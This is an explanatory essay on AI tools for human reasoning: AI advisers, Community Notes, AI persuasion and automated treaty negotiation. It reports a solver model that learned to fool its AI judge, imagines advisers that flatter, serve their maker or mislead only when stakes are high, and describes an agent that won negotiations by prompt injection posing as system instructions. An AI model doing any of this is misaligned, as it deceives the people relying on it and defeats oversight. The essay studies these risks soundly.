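Another approach is to find out which procedures lead people to the truth on questions with known answers, and then use those procedures on questions without them. Finnveden suggests learning what works on forecasts of up to a year and applying it to longer ones. He wants people to be able to understand the lessons, so that they can judge whether each one should carry over. One such lesson might be that arguments from analogy tend to work badly.

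Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for instance with more or less weight on intuition or simplicity. They would test which does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask that one the moral questions.

Both plans assume that good reasoning in one area carries over to another. Merrill and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, since the models that forecast best 30 turns ahead in Freeciv tended to do worse at 210 turns. Carro and colleagues tested a much smaller step: after people had read a debate, they were asked about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6%, which the researchers describe as the benefit transferring. But the p-value was 1.0, so the improvement could easily be chance. In morals, the right answer may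 also depend on starting from the right intuitions, which success in physics would not provide.

Models trained only on old text could at least let researchers test longer forecasts. A researcher could ask a model with no knowledge of events after 1913 to forecast the next thirty years, then check its answers immediately. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and was trained on 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English from before 1913. Another project, Ranke-4B, has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. For recent decades, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents chat models with fixed cutoff dates. It treats their accuracy as a conservative lower bound, because the models cannot have read the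 answers.

Keeping later information out of these models is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had information about a president in 1936, and another, built from London texts of 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". The models are also far smaller than frontier models, so what helps them reason may not help a frontier model. Even a thousand questions about the twentieth century would not be independent tests, because the two world wars affect most of the answers.

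### Self-play and track records

In *self-play*, a model improves by competing against itself, as game-playing programs do. Forethought recommends looking for versions where there is good reason to expect the more truthful side to win.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applied this to mathematics. One model played both a solver and a critic in front of a weaker AI judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic got the rest, so it gained by exposing errors. When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver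 on the correct answers.

This is the best evidence so far that competition can keep an AI judge from being fooled, but the balance between solver and critic was easily upset. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the solver improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Mathematics problems also have known answers. Without them, the solver that was learning to fool the judge would have appeared to improve steadily.

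A published track record is simpler, and Finnveden would start collecting such records early so that people can consult them later. But a record of forecasts gives the minister only indirect evidence about the quality of policy advice, and a new version of the model may be less reliable than the old one.

The usefulness of an adviser's record also depends on why the adviser might be wrong. Suppose four AI systems all wrongly advise the minister against the law. One is simply mistaken because it underestimates how dangerous AI has become. Its other forecasts about AI will probably be too low as well, so its record should reveal the problem.

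Another AI model has detected that she dislikes regulation and slants its advice to match. She can test this by asking again as if she supported the law. If the recommendation changes although the evidence hasn't, she should trust neither answer.

An adviser is harder to catch if it was built to serve its maker, a company that would need a licence. It may be accurate about everything except the company's interests, so its overall record would look excellent. Finnveden suggests asking it questions that differ only in what they imply for the company, then comparing its answers. The minister could also ask a system from a company with opposite interests.

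The last adviser pursues aims of its own. It could give accurate advice for years and mislead her only when the stakes are high enough, and its good record would make her more likely to believe it. Finnveden's test is to instruct an AI to mislead people as subtly as it can and see whether they notice. If they believe terrible forecasts, they should assume that an AI with hidden aims could mislead them too. The test shows how vulnerable they are, but not whether their present adviser has such aims.

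### Trust lock-in

People adopt tools they trust, and they trust a tool more when many others use it. Usually this does no harm. *Trust lock-in* happens when a tool stays trusted because it is already widely used, whether or not it deserves the trust. Someone with an agenda could try to bring this about by presenting a biased tool as neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool arrives first and that commercial incentives lead it to promote itself and disparage competing ones.

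Lock-in is likely to be strongest where answers are hardest to check. Suppose the established tool is right 70% of the time and a new one 80%. If they answer separate sets of yes-or-no questions, a tester needs about 290 answers from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A tester could collect that many answers for monthly forecasts but not for treaties, and no number would be enough for moral questions.

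Releasing a tool early builds familiarity and exposes its flaws, but people may come to depend on a poor version. Forethought doubts that holding back would help, since some tool will be first anyway, and it would be a pity if the people most worried about this lock-in stayed out. The argument is good when a competitor is about to release something, but weaker when nobody else is building the tool, as with much of treaty verification, because the careful developer then decides when lock-in can begin. She could still release early if she makes the tool easy to leave, for example by letting users take their data to a rival.

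### Open tools and outside evaluators

Forethought's main protection against lock-in is openness, which means letting outsiders inspect how a tool reached its conclusion and measure how it behaves, so that they can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Outsiders can sometimes do this without knowing the right answer. For example, they can check whether a tool gives different audiences contradictory answers. They can also test people on a topic after those people have discussed related matters with the tool. If they do worse than others, something is wrong, even if nobody can identify the cause.

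Openness helps less when a question has no agreed answer. An inspector can confirm that a moral argument is consistent, has explicit assumptions and is the same for every user, but the argument may still be wrong. Many of the checks would also miss problems with an adviser that recognises when it is being tested.

An open tool may not persuade suspicious users either. The reader who worried in Forethought's newsletter that both left and right would see bias in a fair model proposed building a separate one with fully public training data, as apparently the only way to win everyone's trust. But hardly anybody could read that much text, so most people would have to trust someone else's account of it. Finnveden's suggestion seems more practical. He proposes that institutions with different political loyalties and enough technical skill all check the same system, so that sceptical voters can rely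 on one they already trust.

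## AI tools for tracking truth in public debate

Voters and journalists also have to decide whom to believe, usually with less time than a minister and no staff. Forethought hopes that AI can help them by making dishonesty a bad strategy. It describes two stable states a society can be in. In the first, people expect honesty, so they look into suspicious claims and think less of anyone they catch lying, which keeps most speakers truthful. In the second, lying stays common because people expect it and liars face few consequences. The tools are meant to push society towards the first state while new technology is changing how people communicate.

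An invented example shows what this requires. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a false claim, and would lose 40 if her whole audience learned that it was false and held it against her. If *p* is the chance that somebody exposes the claim and *q* is the share of the audience that sees the correction, believes it and minds, lying pays as long as

10 > 40 × *p* × *q*

Better detection of false claims won't deter lying unless enough of the audience minds being lied to. If everyone minds, fact-checkers need to expose only a little more than a quarter of false claims to remove the benefit of lying, but if only a fifth do, speakers benefit from lying even when fact-checkers expose every false claim. The tools also have to avoid flagging true claims, or honest speakers will lose support too.

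### Five tools

*Community notes for everything* would attach short notes to misleading content anywhere on the web, as X already does with posts. One AI system would write the notes, and another would predict whether a broad range of readers would find each one helpful, so that notes could appear before many people had rated them. Forethought estimates that this would cost roughly one to ten cents for something as short as a tweet, which is trivial if thousands of people will read it.

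*Rhetoric highlighting* would underline passages that mislead without necessarily being false, such as selective quotations and loaded language. The system would split a text into claims, look up the works it cites and decide which problems to flag. Writers could also run it on their drafts. Constant use would be expensive. A person reading 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page, would use 3 million tokens an hour if the system made five 1,000-token model calls per sentence. That would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds, so the tool makes more sense for texts that many people will read.

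*Reliability tracking* would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind. Some statements are too vague to score. Some public figures would delete their mistakes or stick to safe, boring claims, and others might sue. On contested subjects, Forethought suggests letting users specify which sources they trust. That would make the scores more acceptable, but two camps could then see different scores for the same politician, which would weaken the politician's incentive to be honest with both.

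*Epistemic virtue evals* would test AI systems for bias and flattery. One method is the "flip test", which uses paired questions like those the minister could put to her adviser. Other tests would check whether a model's probabilities are accurate, and whether a careful reader could take any of its statements to mean something false. Forethought doubts that most people would look up the results, but journalists might. The evals would also give developers a target to train towards.

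*Provenance tracing* would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence. A reader might find that a news story relies on a press release about a study of 40 people, or that two reports cite only each other. Mistakes would add up along a chain of citations.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The first of these tools has by far the longest public record. X, then called Twitter, began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write notes on posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple vote would favour the political side with more raters, so X uses *bridging*, which ranks notes by the approval they get from people who usually disagree.

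The algorithm works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, gave the formula it uses to predict how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is a general mean, the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- *i*ₙ is the note's own term, the helpfulness that viewpoints and leniency do not explain.
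- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.

The algorithm chooses all these values together, to make the following total as small as possible over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + *i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ²) + 0.03 × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The last two parts penalize large values. The penalty on the note's own term is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

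Suppose μ is 0.4 and all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0). Right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1. Ninety right-leaning and ten left-leaning people rate each of two notes.

| | Right-leaning raters who approve | Left-leaning raters who approve | Total approval | Note's viewpoint *f*ₙ | Note's own term *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
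| Bridging note | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the right and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the left, which matches the ratings. For the bridging note, it predicts 0.9 for both. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same pattern: a note that divides the two sides gets a large viewpoint term and a small term of its own.

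In 2022, Twitter showed a note publicly if the note's own term was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful if the term was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. Of the two notes, only the bridging note passes under this rule, but both would have passed under an earlier rule that required 84% approval.

The penalties also deal with notes that only one side has rated. If ten right-leaning people approve of a note and nobody else rates it, any values of *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ that add up to 0.6 fit the ratings perfectly. Among those values, the penalties are smallest when *i*ₙ is 0.1 and *f*ₙ is 0.5, so the note stays hidden until people on the left approve of it too.

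The algorithm then removed writers with poor records and raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and ran the calculation again. X has since added more models and filters. Removing people who often disagree with the result keeps out careless raters, but it may also remove people who were right when most others were wrong.

### What the notes achieve

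Bridging measures agreement, which is only a proxy for truth, so a false note can pass if both camps believe it and a true note will fail if one camp rejects it. The evidence on accuracy is still encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. However, those notes cover only one subject, which has plenty of authoritative sources.

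In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed users misleading tweets, with notes for some users and without for others. Notes the algorithm selected made people about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier round found a 41% reduction, but the researchers had used that round to choose among several algorithms, so the figure probably overstates the chosen algorithm's effect. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

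Those effects depend on when the note appears. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts drop by 46% once a post has a note. If 70% of the reposts would have happened before the note appears, the note prevents only about 14% of the total.

X never publishes most Community Notes. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes in their data. It had published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. Some of the unpublished notes were surely bad, but X still seems to publish the smallest share of notes on the subjects people disagree about most.

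X's system may also misrepresent how raters disagree, because it places everyone on a single scale that roughly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, made predictions of unseen ratings 6% more accurate. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also hardly divided raters on the second scale, but 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. A note that cites a public health agency might divide raters this way, since people with the same politics can disagree about whether to believe the agency. X would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement on both scales, and more if it accepted agreement on either. Andreou and Sirivianos do not say which is better.

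The problem for notes in Greek is simpler: they have too few raters. The data contained only 1,921 notes in Greek, with a median of 19 ratings each, against 37 worldwide. X published 7.76% of them. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that the share would have been 11.68%, about the world average, if the notes had attracted as many ratings as others do. A system that covered the whole web would have too few raters on almost every page. Forethought wants AI to predict readers' reactions so that notes can appear faster, and such predictions could also help where raters are scarce. But notes published this way would at first depend on an AI system's guess about what opposing camps would accept, and actual agreement would come later, if at all.

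### Notes written by AI

X has so far left the rating of Community Notes to people. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. Anyone can run an AI writer, but it must meet quality standards before it can publish notes. For example, at least 95% of the links in its last 50 notes must work, and software must find at least 98% of those notes free of abuse.

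X then limits how many notes each AI writer can submit based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would score about 1.4%, based on Miller and colleagues' figures.

The number of Community Notes that X publishes each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program at X's owner, SpaceXAI, partly credit AI writers for the increase. The largest AI writer is their own, built on the company's Grok models. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people write. That is probably right, but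 because their writer is often the first to propose a note, some posts with only AI notes might otherwise have received a human one.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides an outside test. Li and Bakker's AI writer wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre all rated the AI notes higher on average, by about ten percentage points in the centre and by less on the right. But X published 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

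The AI notes did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to cite.

Both sets of results measure what raters thought of the notes, not how many were true. SpaceXAI trains its writer partly on past ratings, and the program drops drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. This is another case of selecting for approval when the goal is truth. Approval from opposing camps is a better target than approval from one person, because a slanted note will usually lose one side's approval. But a writer trained for it could still learn to avoid true statements that annoy somebody, or to repeat a mistake that everyone makes.

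### Persuasion with and without the truth

A chatbot can argue with someone for a quarter of an hour, far longer than it takes to read a one- or two-sentence note beneath a post. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe them. The first finding supports the hopeful view that AI favours true claims because the evidence is on their side and a machine can explain it at length to anyone. The second counts against that view.

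*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

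| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap, but they matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

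The AI seems to have won by making many claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. The researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, but there is no sign that listeners filter out false claims.

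In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on a new decision to donate was detectable either. Participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments for a policy.

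These results suggest that AI does not automatically give true claims an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so people who talk to a persuasive AI depend heavily on its developer for the truth. Participants in these persuasion experiments heard only one side. True claims do better when somebody has a reason to challenge false ones, as in the AI debates that Rahman and colleagues tested. Community Notes also gives each camp a chance to reject the other's notes.

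### Feedback loops

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes some harms to public knowledge that nobody intends. Technology may change the world faster than people can follow, even with good tools. AI can produce large amounts of plausible text in areas where errors are hard to spot, and fake video may make people doubt real recordings. People who let AI do their thinking may get worse at thinking. People may also retreat into bubbles where AI filters everything they see, or keep trusting a poor tool because it came first.

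Governments or companies could also cause harm deliberately, by producing tailored propaganda, sabotaging fact-checking tools, or burying an inconvenient fact under thousands of readable reports about something else. They could use AI to monitor private messages, making people afraid to voice certain thoughts. A company might also bias its assistant without realising, by training it to increase profits.

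Forethought argues that improvement and decline in people's ability to track the truth are both self-reinforcing. People with good information and tools can tell which new tools are worth adopting, while people who are badly misled can't. Today's AI output also becomes training data for later models, and early AI systems shape what users expect and will pay for. Forethought's historical examples are the Scientific Revolution for improvement, and cults that cut their members off from outsiders for decline.

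Such loops have had limits in the past because deceiving a whole society took many willing helpers and because people adapted to new forms of deception. AI could replace the helpers and change things faster than people can adapt. Forethought therefore thinks it "decently likely" that public knowledge will become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

The loops are real, but the conclusion depends on how strong they are. If the first improvement is worth 1 unit and each improvement leads to another half as large, the total never exceeds 2. If each leads to another 1.2 times as large, the total after ten rounds is about 26 and still growing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and examples like the Scientific Revolution come to mind because they went so far. The fading effects in the persuasion experiments suggest that the influence of a single conversation wears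 off, although people who talk to AI every day may be influenced again each time.

A commenter on the article said that most of the work may be getting people to want the truth. People often say and even believe things to stay on good terms with their allies, especially when they feel threatened. A flood of fakes can succeed even if nobody believes them, because people correctly conclude that the truth is hard to find and rely on their own side instead. In the politician's case, *q* would be low however good the tools were.

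In Wojcik and colleagues' survey, notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. The researchers speculate that many people accepted the correction but still felt the tweet expressed a larger truth.

People are more eager to correct their opponents than their allies. Wojcik and colleagues mention earlier research in which contributors mostly chose to rate posts from the other side, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes lean the same way as their writers. Community Notes uses this tendency to show corrections to readers who would never look for them. An opponent writes the note, and readers see it because enough people on their own side approved it.

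Forethought accepts that most people won't look up reliability scores or citation trails, and suggests building these tools into platforms and browsers, or giving them to experts whom others already consult. Building them into a platform would reach far more people, but the platform's owner could remove them whenever honesty became inconvenient.

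## AI in negotiating and verifying agreements

People who agree about the facts can still fail to reach an agreement. Suppose two rival governments accept that using AI to design more capable AI is dangerous, and start negotiating a joint limit on it. The talks could fail for any of four reasons, and AI can help with some much more than others.

### Why bargains fail

Negotiators may face too many possible deals to consider. A treaty with ten open issues and five options for each could take nearly 9.8 million forms. Negotiators often settle one issue at a time and meet in the middle, which misses chances to trade one issue for another. Suppose one government gives 8 points to getting its way on inspections and 2 to the start date, while the other gives 2 and 8. Each gets 5 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 8 if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more. AI should help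 a great deal because a computer can compare millions of packages, provided that it has accurate information about what each side wants.

However, the governments may hide what they want. A government that would accept the limit for almost nothing in return has a reason to claim that it needs large concessions. If both exaggerate, they can miss a deal that both would have accepted. This problem of private information is harder for AI to solve than it looks.

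Even when a good deal is available, each government may fear that the other will secretly break it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that states may therefore refuse to limit their AI development, since doing so alone could leave them at a disadvantage. However many possible deals they find, governments still need a way to detect cheating, and AI might provide part of it.

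Finally, there may be no deal that both governments prefer to no deal. Negotiation researchers call the set of deals acceptable to everyone the *zone of possible agreement*. If one government will accept a limit of at most two years and the other insists on at least five, that zone is empty. AI could help them discover this sooner. It could also suggest adding another issue, such as trade, so that one side can compensate the other.

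The zone of possible agreement may also be smaller than negotiators think, because the public can reject what its leaders have signed. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) builds on research by Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, who looked for peace agreements that both Israelis and Palestinians would accept. They showed national samples agreements with different clauses and estimated how much each clause changed support. The 2026 paper models people's reasons for accepting or rejecting a clause using computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents arguments and the conflicts between them.

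### An automated negotiation, step by step

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI systems might bargain on behalf of people. For the two governments, it would go roughly like this:

1. Each government briefs its own AI delegate. The delegate reads the background documents and asks officials about whatever it can't work out, such as whether they would accept foreign inspectors in return for a later start date.
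2. The delegate models the negotiation and chooses a strategy that should get its government a good deal.
3. Both sides give confidential information to a neutral AI mediator, which does not pass it on. A third party that both governments trust runs the mediator.
4. The mediator searches the possible packages for ones that both sides should like, and proposes one to the delegates.
5. If the proposal raises an important question that a delegate can't answer on its government's behalf, it goes back to the officials and asks.
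6. Each delegate brings its government a proposal, with an analysis of why it would be hard to get more. The officials decide whether to accept.

Forethought concedes that this can't yet be made secure enough for high-stakes negotiations. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a delegate serves its user's real interests rather than telling them what they want to hear. Forethought suggests practising on questions such as office temperature. Both delegates and the mediator might also run on the same company's model. They would then share its blind spots, and a government that distrusted the company would distrust all three.

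Even if engineers solve all of this, the mediator still depends on what the two sides tell it, and they have reasons to mislead it.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. The object could be anything one side might give up for payment, including a government's freedom to pursue a line of research.

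In Myerson and Satterthwaite's standard example, an object is worth *s* to the seller and *b* to the buyer. Each side knows its own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally the object would change hands whenever *b* is greater than *s*, for a total gain of *b* − *s*. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can achieve every worthwhile trade while also making honesty each side's best strategy, ensuring that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and requiring no outside money.

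The obstacle is that both sides profit from misreporting. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, and a mediator sets the price halfway between the values they report. If both are honest, the price is 0.5 and each gains 0.1. If the seller claims that the object is worth 0.5 to her, the price rises to 0.55 and she gains 0.15. The buyer has the same reason to understate his value. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite Chatterjee and Samuelson, who worked out where this leads:

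seller's report = ⅔*s* + ¼

buyer's report = ⅔*b* + 1/12

The seller now reports 0.52 and the buyer 0.48. The mediator sees no room for a deal, although both would have gained from one.

To keep people honest, the rules have to leave each side with at least as much as it could get by misreporting. That is expensive, and only the gains from trade can pay for it. In this example, the requirement is that

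average of (*b* − *s*) over the trades that take place ≥ ½

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be only ⅓, below the required ½. The rules must therefore block the least valuable trades. If they allow only trades with a gain of at least *d*, the average gain is *d* + (1 − *d*)/3, which reaches ½ when *d* = ¼. The best workable rules allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼.

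To find the cost, call the gain *g*. Large gains are rarer than small ones, and *g* has a probability density of 1 − *g*. The expected gains are

with every worthwhile trade: ∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 0 to 1 = 1/6

with the best workable rules: ∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from ¼ to 1 = 9/64

The ratio is 27/32, or about 84%. These rules block 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the value, because the blocked trades are the least valuable ones.

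### Clever mediators and verifying mediators

A more intelligent mediator can't improve on 84%. It could search every package and keep every secret, but it would still know only what the two sides chose to report. The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules because of the revelation principle. If we know how each kind of buyer and seller would behave under a set of rules, a mediator could ask for their true values, work out what they would have done and impose the same result, and nobody would gain by lying to it. So if no arrangement in which both sides report honestly can beat 84%, no other arrangement can either. In this example, Chatterjee and Samuelson's simple rule of splitting the difference between two exaggerated reports already reaches the limit.

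A mediator that can verify what the object is worth to each side might do better. The theorem assumes that nobody can prove this, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes on it. If an AI system could examine the seller's accounts and confirm that her value was 0.4, it could approve every worthwhile trade. People rarely let a rival's accountant do this, because the accountant will remember what he saw. An AI system that deletes the data afterwards might be more acceptable.

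Having an AI system read each party's internal documents to work out what terms it would accept would work better for companies than for governments. A company's accounts record its costs, but only a few leaders may know whether their government would accept a limit on AI, and they may not have written it down. They would also have a reason to write misleading memos if they knew an AI system would read them.

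Some ways around the theorem need no verification. An outsider could subsidise the bargaining, but in the example the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, which equals the total gains from trade. The Ohio State notes also describe a case in which each person starts with half of the object. Both report a value, and the person who reports the higher value buys the other out for a third of that value. Honesty is now the best strategy, because neither person knows when reporting whether they will be buying or selling. The object always goes to the person who values it more. Something similar may apply to governments that agree how to share the benefits of AI before they know which of them will be ahead.

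Real negotiators may not be rational enough to exploit the rules. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) models this by replacing perfectly strategic traders with ones who think only a few steps ahead. Much of Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis still applied when the mediator could observe how far ahead each trader thinks. When it could not, the only way to keep traders honest was simply to announce a price. In any case, AI delegates would presumably exploit the rules better than people do.

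AI advisers might also make bargaining harder by telling each government exactly what a treaty is worth to it. *Information structures in bilateral trade* (2023) found that traders with only a rough idea of what the object is worth to them can achieve 88.9% of the possible gains in the same example, because they have less private knowledge to exploit.

### How much the limit matters

The 84% depends on the example, but the best workable rules for this kind of bargaining always achieve at least half of the possible gains, whatever the likely values of the two sides. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*. The loss also shrinks when many people trade. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a mechanism that gives up at most the least valuable of *k* profitable trades, and so achieves at least 1 − 1/*k* of the gains, or 90% with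 ten trades. Two great powers bargaining over a single treaty don't have this advantage.

The theorem also applies only when the two ranges of values overlap. If both governments know that avoiding a disaster is worth more to one than a limit could cost the other, both would always accept a fixed price between the two figures. Private information is therefore a bigger obstacle when people disagree about the danger than when they all consider it enormous.

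When private information prevents a deal, the status quo continues, which for two governments in an AI race means they keep racing. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) showed that, for a broad class of preferences, private information biases even the most efficient bargaining towards the status quo.

### What experiments have found

Most of the experimental evidence concerns much smaller bargains. In the largest study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025), people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with one another. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, produced 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent faced every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The buyer and seller of the chair could only divide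 a fixed sum, while the contracts covered several issues, so agents could concede on one in return for gains on another.

The researchers used a language model to rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached more deals and earned more points overall, but in contract negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations were longer and more often ended without one. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents broke off talks with it so often that it struggled to gain much. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so some of its apparent benefit may come from other features of the warm agents' instructions.

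Two agents are especially relevant to treaties. NegoMate, the overall winner, prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its aims, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Human negotiators know they should do this, but seldom have time to do it so thoroughly. "Inject+Voss" sent messages that looked like system instructions and asked for three of its opponent's offers, from the opening one to the final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." This trick, called prompt injection, often worked, and the agent was among the best at getting value for itself.

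A government that expects this to happen will not tell its delegate the truth, which makes briefing one pointless. The opposing agents also rated Inject+Voss poorly, but a poor rating offers little protection in a single high-stakes negotiation where nobody expects to meet again. Vaccaro and colleagues tested only one-off bargains between AI agents, so their results don't show how people would respond or how parties with a long history would behave.

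*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would use AI help in a negotiation. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their own ideas, and one with a delegate that could act for them. All three used the same model. People most often preferred the adviser (44%), and few preferred the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. With the other two, people often altered or ignored good proposals. When some players used the delegate, even those who did not use it gained 21.6% more, because it made better offers. The game was highly simplified, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold in other kinds of negotiation.

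AI has also done fairly well as a mediator between people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested significantly more trade-offs. It may also have helped people find deals that benefited both sides, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. In the one scenario tested in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system estimated people's preferences with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators. These results suggest AI is already useful for finding trades between issues, at least when people have little reason to hide what they want.

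Diplomacy is harder for AI. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on peace negotiations, tested six leading AI systems on situations from its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. The best system, ChatGPT, scored 47.0, just short of the pass mark of 50. IFIT set both the test and the pass mark, so the improvement over a year is more informative than the failure to pass. The test measured advice to peacemakers, and a system that gives mediocre advice could still be good at searching through possible packages of terms.

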